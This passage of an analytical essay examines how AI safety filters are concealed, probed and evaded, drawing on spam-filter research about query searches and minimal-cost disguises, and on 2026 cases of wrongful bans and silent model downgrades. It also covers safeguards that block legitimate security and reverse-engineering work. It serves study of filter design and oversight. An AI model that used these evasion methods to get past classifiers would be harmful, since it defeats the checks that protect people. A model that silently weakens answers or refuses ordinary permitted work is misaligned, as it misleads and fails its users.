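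These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's post gives no figures for either kind of filter. The harm from a hidden mistake also depends on how much weaker the answer is. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes being visibly switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice, so hiding it would have done little harm.

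### How often models deflect

A model can also avoid a question without openly refusing it, and without any company announcing a policy. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 1,118 sensitive questions and statements, translated them into 13 languages and put a selection to 15 models. They connected to the online models through 12 countries, and gathered more than 700,000 replies in all.

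The researchers distinguished two kinds of moderation. In hard moderation, the model openly refuses or returns an empty reply. In soft moderation, it replies but evades the question, leaves out sensitive details, buries the answer in warnings, changes the subject or gives false information. The researchers used three language models to identify refusals, and two language models and a classifier they had trained for the purpose to detect soft moderation.

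Soft moderation was more common than open refusal in every category. Models moderated 53% of hate speech prompts in total but openly refused only 9%, so about 44% received a soft reply without an open refusal. For sexual content, models openly refused 22% of prompts and gave another 21% or so a soft reply without an open refusal. Total moderation was much lower for politics (17%) and religion (13%).

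These figures overstate how often the models concealed anything. The most common type of soft moderation was an ethical objection, such as telling someone who insults a group that all people deserve respect, which a user can hardly miss. The results also varied by classifier. The team's own classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while Gemini found it in about 16% and ChatGPT in about 17%. Two people who checked more than 12,000 classifications found the team's classifier 91% accurate.

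The researchers also chose prompts likely to trigger moderation, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study measures what users received, not what companies intended. For example, the Chinese model Qwen 3 repeated the Chinese government's denial that it had set up re-education camps when asked about the persecution of Uyghurs. This false answer could come from a deliberate rule or from biased training data, and the user can't tell which.

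The type of moderation also varied with the language. Open refusals were most common in German, at 13% of prompts. Soft moderation affected 14% of German prompts and 25% of Zulu prompts. German speakers were therefore more likely to know when a model had turned them down.

### What a hidden verdict still reveals

Even when the service doesn't announce a verdict, users can sometimes infer it from the length and speed of the reply. In the same study, moderated replies from online models had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the rest, and took 3.3 seconds instead of 6.0. But the lengths overlap so much that even the best cutoff would correctly sort only about 70% of an evenly mixed set of replies (the largest gap between the two distributions was 39 percentage points). The moderated replies also include open refusals, which are usually short, so a carefully weakened answer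 would probably be harder to spot.

The quality of the answers can be a better clue that a user has been filtered. In February 2026 a customer using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that it had suddenly become slower and that its answers felt different. The customer reports in *Ask HN* (2026) that the logs then showed the older GPT-5.2 answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The cause was probably a cybersecurity check. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that its monitors might affect legitimate developers while it adjusted them.

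OpenAI also moved towards disclosure. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* relays what appears to be the company's plan to notify users whose requests it was rerouting. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that by April, users could see the rerouting in a notice and in the response logs.

Someone who is deliberately testing a filter can be more systematic than this customer. Suppose they have a set of tasks with easily checked answers, and the full model solves 90% of the tasks while the weakened model solves 10%. By submitting three tasks and going by the majority result, they can identify the version correctly about 97% of the time. If the two models solve 60% and 30%, the same accuracy takes about 40 tasks. A ten-step search that would take ten messages if the filter showed its verdict would then take 30 in the first case and about 400 in the second.

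Concealment therefore slows a search without stopping it, somewhat as random noise does. Weakening an answer enough to make it useless for causing harm also usually makes the change easy to detect, so a company that wants to hide the filtering may have to leave the answer useful.

Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* disagreed about how useful it is to slow down people testing a filter by hiding it from them. One argued that a well-funded laboratory would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals, so hiding the filter would mostly fool ordinary people, as shadowbanning does. Others replied that an outsider who has never seen the full model's work on a subject may not know what to look for, and that the extra messages needed to test the filter give the company more chances to notice the attempt.

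The second reply is stronger because it combines concealment with a stateful filter. But honest users may also send more messages. If the model produces its best work only some of the time, users who want that work will ask repeatedly and keep the best answer. One commenter pointed out that this would make honest users look more like attackers.

### Who acts on a weakened answer

Hiding the filtering is most likely to deceive honest users, who aren't its target, because they typically ask once and trust the result. People testing the filter expect to be filtered and compare many answers, so they are less likely to be fooled.

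Silent weakening could do a lot of harm in security work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity, where the risks seem greater. Fable 5 could appear to search a service for flaws but report only trivial ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell whether there were others. But an engineer checking her own company's service would get the same report, and might release it believing it was safe. If Fable 5 visibly refused, she would at least know that it hadn't checked the service.

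Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the company loses information it needs to improve the filter and some of the pressure to do so. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken fallbacks and said these reports help it tune the classifiers. If the biology fallbacks that Anthropic reduced in August had been invisible, outsiders couldn't have complained about them or seen the improvement. A company could also quietly extend a hidden filter to new subjects, and users would notice only that the model seemed to have got worse.

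Hiding the filter may also harm people who are never filtered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes asking friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the restriction. Almost none could tell, and they became very reluctant to use the model. A hidden restriction gives everyone working near the subject a reason to doubt every poor answer, whereas a notice harms only the people who receive it. Hidden filtering also undermines outside testing, because a low score might come from the model or from the filter.

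Anthropic could have avoided this suspicion by leaving the restriction out of its system card. But then every employee who knew about it would have had to keep it secret, and a leak would have done far more damage than the disclosure did. A company that doesn't tell users when their answers have been filtered must either disclose that it weakens some answers or risk a leak.

### Duties to give reasons

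European law already limits this kind of secrecy on social platforms. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when restricting their content for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The duty covers removing posts, making them less visible, cutting off payments and suspending accounts. The law's introductory text includes shadowbanning. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the service applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.

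Lawmakers made an exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. They thus accepted the argument for hiding filtering from spammers, but not from ordinary users whose posts break the rules.

The duty in Article 17 fits chatbot refusals poorly. It protects information that users provide and that a hosting service stores at their request. A chatbot that refuses to answer, or deliberately answers badly, withholds text that the user never provided. The user did provide the question, but it had no audience, so the company could not hide it from anyone. On a plain reading, then, Article 17 would not have required Anthropic to tell users that it had weakened an answer.

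Other decisions by AI companies come closer. Taking down a conversation or custom chatbot that a user has published through the service looks much like removing a post. Suspending an account is also on the list, although it is debatable whether a chatbot that merely saves its users' conversations is a hosting service. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes a borderline case in which OpenAI reroutes all of a user's requests to a weaker model after repeated flags. A user could argue that this suspends part of the service.

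Consumer law may offer a better route. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders from hiding information that consumers need to decide what to buy, and a paying subscriber might want to know that the advertised model is sometimes deliberately made to perform worse. However, those rules protect people buying for private use, so they would have done little for the AI developers targeted by Anthropic's restriction.

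## What spammers' tests of mail filters showed about keeping limits secret

The choice between the four responses depends partly on how many test messages outsiders need to learn a filter's limit, and on what raises that number. If a few dozen are enough, the company has to choose a limit that is still safe once people know it. If it takes hundreds of thousands, counting attempts or hiding results could stop most people from finding the limit. The best evidence comes from spam filters, which researchers began testing in this way in 2004.

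### Ten thousand versions of one message

John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, an email filter that learned from its user's mail which words were typical of spam and which of legitimate messages. In early 2004 he told a conference at MIT how he had tried to get spam past it.

Graham-Cumming first added random words to a short spam message without using any information about which versions arrived. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that only 0.04% of these versions got through. In a second test, he sent himself 10,000 versions, recorded which ones arrived, and used the results to train a second filter against the first. According to a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), this "evil" filter produced a short list of words, any one of which would get the message into his inbox.

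The added words were random both times, so the difference came from knowing the results. Even a few successes help, because each one narrows the search to the words in that message.

Email programs could easily cut off this feedback by not loading remote images. Each test message contained one, and when the recipient opened the message, the email program fetched the image from the sender's server, which revealed that the message had arrived. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood was glad that Microsoft's Outlook Express had begun to block such images in messages from strangers, because he thought spammers with this feedback might defeat any filter. A chatbot company can't cut off feedback as easily, because it has to answer the same people who are probing its filter.

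Spammers who get no feedback can still guess which words will get a message past a filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added 100 common English words to a spam message and tried 1,000 such versions on two filters. SpamBayes accepted 943 of them as legitimate, while CRM114 accepted none. Critics objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information that filters rely on. Graham-Cumming also found a substitute for feedback, though it worked less well than testing. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker* (2004), he writes that his filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online as purely legitimate.

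The list from the 10,000 messages was useful only against Graham-Cumming's inbox because POPFile had learned from his own mail, as several Slashdot commenters pointed out. Wittel and Wu considered the attack impractical against a single user but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. Chatbot filters are usually shared by many users. If 10,000 attempts reveal a gap in a filter that serves millions of people, all of them can use it.

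### Filtering as a game with costs on both sides

POPFile treated the added words like any others in a message. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues designed a filter to account for spammers adding such words. They modeled filtering as a game in which each side weighs its gains against its losses.

In the experiments, the defender gains 1 point for every message the filter sorts correctly and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. The defender loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for each added word. In that version, a spammer who has to add more than 20 words to get a message through loses more than they gain.

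The defender moves first and trains an ordinary filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer, who knows this filter completely, finds the cheapest disguise for each blocked message and uses it if the disguise costs less than it would earn. The defender then works out what the spammer would do and builds a new filter that accounts for this.

The new filter has to estimate how likely a spammer is to send a given message *x*′. To do this, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into *x*′:

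P(*x*′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* for which A(*x*) = *x*′

Here A(*x*) is the spammer's best disguise for *x*, or *x* itself if no disguise is needed or worthwhile. A message can therefore look suspicious because it matches what a disguised advertisement would look like. A message that resembles undisguised spam, however, becomes less suspicious, because a competent spammer would have disguised it.

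Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam and 2,412 were legitimate. With the cost of a blocked legitimate message set at 10, the filters missed this many spam messages:

| What the spammer did | Missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Missed by the filter that expected it (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Added words, at a fixed price per word | 481 | 93 |
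| Added words, at a price per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. The ordinary filter blocked two, and the new one blocked none, or one when the spammer used synonyms.

These results suggest that a defender can do well without keeping the original filter secret, provided that it knows what the attacker can do and how much effort that takes. But the setup favors the defender, because the spammer knows everything about the first filter and nothing about its replacement. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the contest never reached a stable outcome. The filter began treating words that spammers had used in one round as suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and by the next round the filter treated those words as innocent again. The defender's results alternated between two levels.

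### The cheapest message that gets through

A real spammer has to find out how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many test messages this takes. Their definitions are still useful for thinking about any filter that people probe.

Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. The attacker can then query the filter by sending any message and seeing whether the filter flags it.

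The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how much worse a message is than the one the attacker would ideally send. Lowd and Meek mostly use a linear cost, which adds up the changes to each feature of the message:

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*ᵃ|

In this formula, *xᵢ* is the value of feature *i* in the message, *xᵢ*ᵃ is its value in the ideal message, and *aᵢ* is the weight given to changing it. Removing the name of the product from an advertisement would have a high weight, for example, and adding an irrelevant word a low one. If every weight is 1 and the features are words, the formula gives the number of words added or removed.

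The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest message that the filter allows. Writing *c*(*x*) = 0 for an allowed message, it is

MAC(*c*, *a*) = min *a*(*x*), over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0

Suppose the toy filter blocks everything above 0.7 and an attacker wants an answer to a request at 0.9. The minimal adversarial cost, measured as distance from 0.9, is 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises it to 0.4. A safety margin therefore increases how far even the best disguise must lower the score, while secrecy affects only how many queries the attacker needs to find that disguise.

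Lowd and Meek call a type of filter "learnable" if some algorithm can always find a lowest-cost allowed message within a limited number of queries. That number must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. If the algorithm can only guarantee a message with at most *k* times the minimum cost, the type of filter is *k*-learnable. Finding such a message is much easier than copying the whole filter, the task that Vorobeychik and Li's later theorem covers.

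Their main theorems are about linear filters, which included many spam filters of the time. A linear filter gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features it finds in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

- If the features can take any numerical value, an attacker with linear costs can get as close to the minimum as desired. In the paper's terms, the filter is (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero.
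- If each feature is either present or absent, as with words, and every change costs the same, the filter is 2-learnable. The attacker can always find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

Lowd and Meek also proved that fully understanding such a filter can be very hard. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. An attacker can still find a way past the filter with little effort.

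Some filters are harder to search. If a filter allows exactly two messages and blocks everything else, an attacker who knows the one less useful to them can find the other only by luck or by trying a vast number of possibilities. Linear filters are easier to search because their rule has a simple structure, so the result of one query helps the attacker predict how the filter will treat many other messages.

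### What the search took in practice

Lowd and Meek then tested the theory on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained two linear filters, each with almost 290,000 features. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type for spam, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, whose training focuses on the difference between the two kinds of mail. They set both thresholds so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate messages, although some of that apparent error came from inconsistent labelling.

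The simulated attacker didn't know the 290,000 features. It could change only words from a list, which contained either 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common ones or 1,000 chosen at random. Every change cost 1. The researchers ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, with these results:

| Word list | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed | Median cost above the minimum |
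|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 | 14% |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 | 10% |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 | 11% |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 | 12% |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 | 16% |

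The attacker did much better than the theorem guarantees. No message needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, and the typical one was within 17% of it. The algorithm was designed to be easy to analyse, not to save queries, so a determined spammer could probably have used fewer.

But the table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a single word that made the difference between a blocked message and an allowed one. These were 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. If we count these runs as endless searches, the median over all maximum entropy runs rises to roughly the 69th percentile of the successful ones. A typical search was therefore longer than the table suggests.

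The failures happened because the attacker could change only the body of the message, and other features sometimes determined the verdict on their own. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. Still, a filter is harder to search when its verdict depends on things the attacker can't easily change, such as the sender reputations Gmail used.

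### Accuracy, secrecy and the price of a word

The maximum entropy filter was better than naive Bayes by the usual measure. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper based on the same Hotmail data, reports that it missed 31% less spam when both filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail. Yet spammers would need less than half as many queries to search it, and fewer words to get past it, than with naive Bayes.

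The filter was easier to beat than naive Bayes because it relied heavily on a few strong clues. Its most favourable feature provided 63% of the change in score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to discourage large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. A company that compares filters only on ordinary traffic could therefore pick the one that is easier to evade.

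The companion paper also shows how much feedback is worth. It measures how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, first with educated guesses alone and then with two kinds of search:

| Attacker's information | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
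| Thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without feedback, spammers would have had to add about four times as many words to beat one filter and 17 times as many to beat the other. Withholding feedback therefore helped, but it didn't make the filters secure, because the best guesses still got half of the blocked spam through with 150 words or fewer.

Whether a search is worthwhile depends on what the attacker can do with the result. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Spammers can justify many queries because they profit from volume. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon may need only one answer, but may value it enough to make just as many queries.

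### Getting past a filter without mapping it

Lowd and Meek's method for numerical features first works out the filter's weights, then uses them to find a message that gets past the filter with little change from the one the spammer wanted to send. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that an attacker can find such a message without working out the weights, and that this works for a much larger family of filters.

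A region is convex if a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. Nelson and colleagues studied filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex. These include all linear filters, as well as detectors that draw a sphere around normal activity and block everything outside it.

Learning the whole boundary of such a filter can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker needs only polynomially many to find an allowed message that is almost as close as possible to the one they want to send, if closeness is measured by adding up the changes to each feature. The search narrows to the area around the best message and leaves most of the boundary unexplored. So even if nobody could reconstruct a company's filter, the company can't conclude that the filter is safe.

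A search that needs only a polynomial number of queries can still be impossible in practice, depending on whether the blocked or the allowed region is convex. Suppose a filter has 1,000 features and the search needs nine halvings to reach the desired precision. If the blocked region is convex, the researchers' method needs at most about 14,000 queries, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000. If the allowed region is convex, the number of queries their method needs grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, and 1,000⁵ is a million billion. Nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist, but the difference suggests that a filter which allows only what resembles normal use may be much harder to search than one which blocks only what resembles a known attack. Such a filter will also block more harmless requests that happen to be unusual.

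How hard a filter is to evade depends as much on how the attacker measures changes to a message as on the filter itself. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), a longer paper by the same team, considers an attacker who tries to minimize the straight-line distance between the disguised message and the ideal one. Small changes to many features at once add little to this distance, so the best disguise could combine features in any proportion, and there are too many combinations to check. When the blocked region is convex, no efficient method can guarantee finding a disguise whose distance is within any fixed percentage of the minimum.

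All of these results assume that the attacker knows the features, can test any combination of them, and faces a filter that doesn't change. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may all fail in practice.

### Words and meanings

The spammer's task was easier than a chatbot user's in one important way. A linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so a spammer who finds that a word helps can use it again. Filters for language models respond to words in context, so a user has no list of 23,000 features to work through.

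An attacker who knew the features of a modern filter would still have trouble using them. *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, points out that the attacker has to turn a desired combination of features back into a real email, and that some combinations don't correspond to any email. This is even harder when a filter reads a model's activations, because the features are thousands of numbers that no user chooses directly.

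The position paper also predicts that no efficient search can work for every filter whose blocked or allowed region is a single connected area of any shape. Such regions can contain many messages that any small change would make worse, even though a much better message exists elsewhere. The boundary of a large neural network could easily be like this.

Disguises also hurt a chatbot user's results more than a spammer's. A person reading spam can ignore a paragraph of irrelevant words, but a language model processes everything in the request. The disguises that beat Cunningham and colleagues' earlier filters also made the model's answers much less accurate. In Lowd and Meek's terms, the minimal adversarial cost is probably higher for language models than for spam.

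The theorems don't show that language filters are safe. They concern guaranteed success with nearly the smallest possible change to a message, and an attacker may settle for any useful answer. A single automatic disguise, with no search, often beat Kramár and colleagues' classifier. Attackers can also now easily produce many fluent rewordings of a request with language models while keeping its meaning, which spammers in 2005 could not do.

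For these reasons, the query counts from spam research don't apply to AI content filters. Anthropic's testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk weakness. That figure measures something different from Lowd and Meek's medians, although it falls within their range. The more general findings are more likely to hold: feedback makes a search far more productive, sharing a filter multiplies the reward for getting past it, and an attacker can do so without understanding how the filter works.

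### Free and monitored test accounts

In Lowd and Meek's study, a spammer sends test messages to an account that the target filter protects. Anyone can open such an account at a free email service, and because the spammer owns it, no recipient will report the messages. The researchers counted queries but did not account for the spammer's risk of being noticed.

Nelson and colleagues treat the number of queries as a second burden on attackers, since making many queries arouses suspicion, and note that attackers respond by opening more accounts or slowing down. A chatbot company is well placed to increase this burden because it sees every query and can link it to an account. Suppose the filter flags half of an attacker's queries and the company closes an account after ten flags. A search of 9,000 queries would use up 450 accounts, and one of 261,000 would use up about 13,000. Needing 13,000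 accounts is a large but not prohibitive obstacle, given that the campaign to copy Claude's abilities used 24,000.

The search can also expose the attacker. Nelson and colleagues note in a footnote that their method makes it easier to infer what the attacker wants because it starts from the message the attacker hopes to send. Someone looking for the mildest disguise for a harmful request has to keep sending requests close to it, and a stateful filter can look for that pattern.

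A company loses this advantage if attackers can get a copy of the filter. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3 and test it as often as they like, without an account and without being flagged. A service that relies only on such a filter should assume that some of its users already know where the limit is.

Returning scores is nearly as bad for simple filters. Nelson and colleagues note that if a linear filter reveals its score for each message, an attacker can calculate every weight with one query more than the number of features. An attacker could therefore learn the complete rule of a filter that tracks 1,000 words in 1,001 queries. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who saw only verdicts, typically needed at least nine times as many queries to find a single good message. No such formula exists for large neural networks, but a score still shows an attacker whether a change helped, which a verdict alone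 often doesn't.

### Fixed and retrained filters

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They rejected random answers because an attacker can average them out with more queries. They doubted Dalvi and colleagues' approach because it assumes the attacker knows the filter but not how the defender has adjusted it.

In their retraining experiment, the researchers disguised spam with the words their searches had found. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. The researchers added disguised spam to the training data, gave it extra weight, and retrained both filters. On new messages with the same kind of disguise, the retrained filters blocked at most 0.15% less spam than before the attack, and in most cases slightly more, so the large difference between the two filters disappeared.

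This works only if the defender is faster than the spammers. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a company can retrain its filter before spammers find new words. Zdziarski (2008), a filter developer, complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had degenerated into the cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter authors that its supporters thought they had avoided.

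AI companies may do better, because searching their filters for weaknesses can take a long time. Anthropic's testers spent 1,700 hours on its filter, about a month's work for a team of ten, and the company has retrained a classifier within weeks. But it has to know that someone has found a weakness before it can respond, and successful attackers, unlike people who receive spam, have no reason to report one.

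Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 junk messages to a spam filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts, and its detection rate fell from 99.8% to about 97%. He considered the attack impractical, and a filter that doesn't learn from its own unchecked verdicts would avoid it.

The opposite mistake is to treat everything a suspected attacker sends as harmful. Nelson and colleagues warn that this may stop the evasion but cause many false positives, because some of the attacker's queries are harmless and the filter will learn to block similar messages. An attacker could cause these false positives on purpose. They could also occur without an attacker if the company retrains its filter on repeated attempts by honest people whose requests it had wrongly blocked.

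## Telling an attacker from a wrongly blocked user

Honest users reword a request and try again when a filter has blocked it by mistake, so one error can create a long record of behaviour that looks suspicious. A company that treats repeated attempts as evidence against a user, or retrains its filter on those attempts, assumes that attackers make more of them than honest people do.

### How one mistake leads to another

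Suppose a filter wrongly blocks two of an honest user's questions a month. The user rewords a blocked question 80% of the time, and the filter blocks 70% of the new versions because they are still about the same subject. Each block then has a 56% chance of leading to another, so about one mistake in ten leads to a run of five blocks (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1). This user would have such a run about every five months.

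If an attacker rewords 95% of blocked requests and the filter blocks the new versions equally often, the attacker reaches five blocks in a row about 20% of the time. That is about twice as often as a wrongly blocked user does, so a run of five only doubles the odds that the user is an attacker. If one in 10,000 blocked users is an attacker, then so is about one in 5,000 users with five blocks in a row.

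The five blocks are weak evidence of an attack because they mostly have the same cause. A stateful filter could count them as one flag. A human reviewer should start with the first blocked message, because if that block was a mistake, the user had a good reason for the later attempts.

A request by itself often doesn't show whether the user is an attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threats the company sees in a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, change some code or build a website, which can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Biology has the same problem. In an example from Anthropic, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, so their questions would have looked a lot like those of a poisoner.

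### When attackers are rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. Its detector catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 95 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so only about 9% of the users it flags are attackers (95 ÷ 1,095).

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the number of attackers, which the company doesn't know. It would be about 49% with 1,000 attackers, but less than 1% with ten.

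A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose it catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of other people, and the company acts only when both signals flag someone. If the errors are independent, the second signal also flags 76 of the 95 attackers but only 50 of the 1,000 innocent people, so 60% of the people flagged by both are attackers.

But the errors may not be independent. If both signals react to the vocabulary of computer security, the second will flag many of the same innocent people as the first:

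| Share of the 1,000 innocent people whom the second signal also flags | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 76 | 50 | 60% |
| 20% | 76 | 200 | 28% |
| 40% | 76 | 400 | 16% |
| 80% | 76 | 800 | 9% |

In the last row, the second signal flags innocent people and attackers at the same rate, so the company gains nothing and no longer catches 19 attackers. A count of blocked rewordings is likely to be this kind of signal, because the filter that made the first mistake also produces the count. Evidence from outside the filter should work better, such as a stolen payment card or a link to an account the company has already closed for a proven attack.

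### What a flag can justify

Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *b* the harm prevented by penalizing an attacker, and *c* the harm done by penalizing an innocent person. The penalty is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. With 95 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, *b* must be more than about 10.5 times *c*.

A question about the user's purpose can easily meet that condition, as can an extra check that delays the answer by a minute. Suspension probably can't, because an honest person may lose their work and their credit, while an attacker who planned for it just moves to the next account. If the subject is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even a 9% chance is a good reason to withhold the answer, but the company can do that without closing the account.

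Human review before suspension would be feasible in this example, since one person could review all 1,095 cases in about seven weeks, at 15 minutes each. But the reviewers would have to be very accurate. If they judged 90% of each group correctly, they would suspend about 86 attackers and 100 innocent people, so more than half of the suspensions would still be wrong. At 99% accuracy, they would suspend 94 attackers and ten innocent people.

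### Disputed blocks and bans in 2026

凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the best-documented mistake, OpenAI's ban of a security researcher who had analysed a Samsung television's software. The researcher, who posts on X as log4j, published the analysis on 21 October and reported two days later that OpenAI had closed their account for "cyber abuse". They said the ban also wiped out about $500 in credit, and insisted that they had only studied their own device and never used OpenAI's tools to look for exploits. On 3 November, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

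OpenAI thus confirmed the mistake, but its email didn't explain the cause or mention reverse engineering (here, taking apart a device's or program's software, not working out a filter's rule). Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that other people received warnings or restrictions after using Codex on hardware or on their own code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer quoted in the article, called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and wrote that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. This is the best available explanation, but it comes from a post on X and doesn't establish that every banned user was innocent.

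Koebler argues that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. At least in OpenAI's case, the apology and the restored account fit Gogineni's explanation better.

According to Koebler, Claude users complained instead that Claude Code refused to reverse-engineer programs. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) found reports of account bans only at OpenAI. Claude Code's refusals may not have been mistakes, because Anthropic states in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". A user may reasonably object to that rule, but appealing a flag as a mistake won't change it.

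Defenders can also run into these safeguards in an emergency. According to 凤凰网, the AI company Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Fable when it investigated a break-in by one of OpenAI's internal models. The safeguards misclassified the company's logs of the break-in as an attack and blocked many of its requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions. The product engineer whose work Claude Code interrupted also turned to an open-weight model, which ./techtipsy says confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it. In both cases the block delayed the defenders, and the company that imposed it could no longer see their work.

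In other cases, the user's word is the only evidence. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, a recruiter, describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for security jobs. The résumés mentioned exploit development and penetration testing, and OpenAI closed the account. Screening résumés this way could plausibly produce a run of suspicious messages without any harmful request. OpenAI's staff moved the case to a private support ticket, so the public thread doesn't show who was right. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, another user guesses that their account was deactivated because of commands they used to move their own servers.

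Because Fable 5's original restriction on AI development was invisible, AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether they had grounds to complain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests, but that doesn't show whether the restriction had weakened any particular safety researcher's answers.

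Public disputes over bans are a poor guide to how often companies make mistakes. People who believe they are innocent have the most reason to publicise a ban, and a guilty person would tell much the same story. Companies usually say little about individual cases, partly for good privacy reasons.

A respectable profession doesn't show that a user is harmless either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases. "Could support" describes the research, not the scientists' intentions, so these cases don't prove that any of them wanted a weapon. But a company that exempted every working scientist from its filters would miss some of the cases that worry it most.

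### Notice and appeals

People can challenge a flag only if they know about it. *OpenAI Bans Plus Subscriber for "Cyber Abuse" With No In-App Warning* relays a two-year customer's account of being sent four warning emails, all of which went to spam. The customer reports seeing no warning in the app and learning of the ban only when they tried to log in. If this is accurate, the spam filter hid the warnings by mistake. A notice inside the app would avoid this.

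A notice also has to be specific enough for the user to answer. A recruiter learns almost nothing from the label "cyber abuse", but the date and subject of the conversation would let her explain the résumés. An attacker, who already knows which conversations were attacks, would learn something from these details too, but much less than from the filter's score or the exact words that triggered it.

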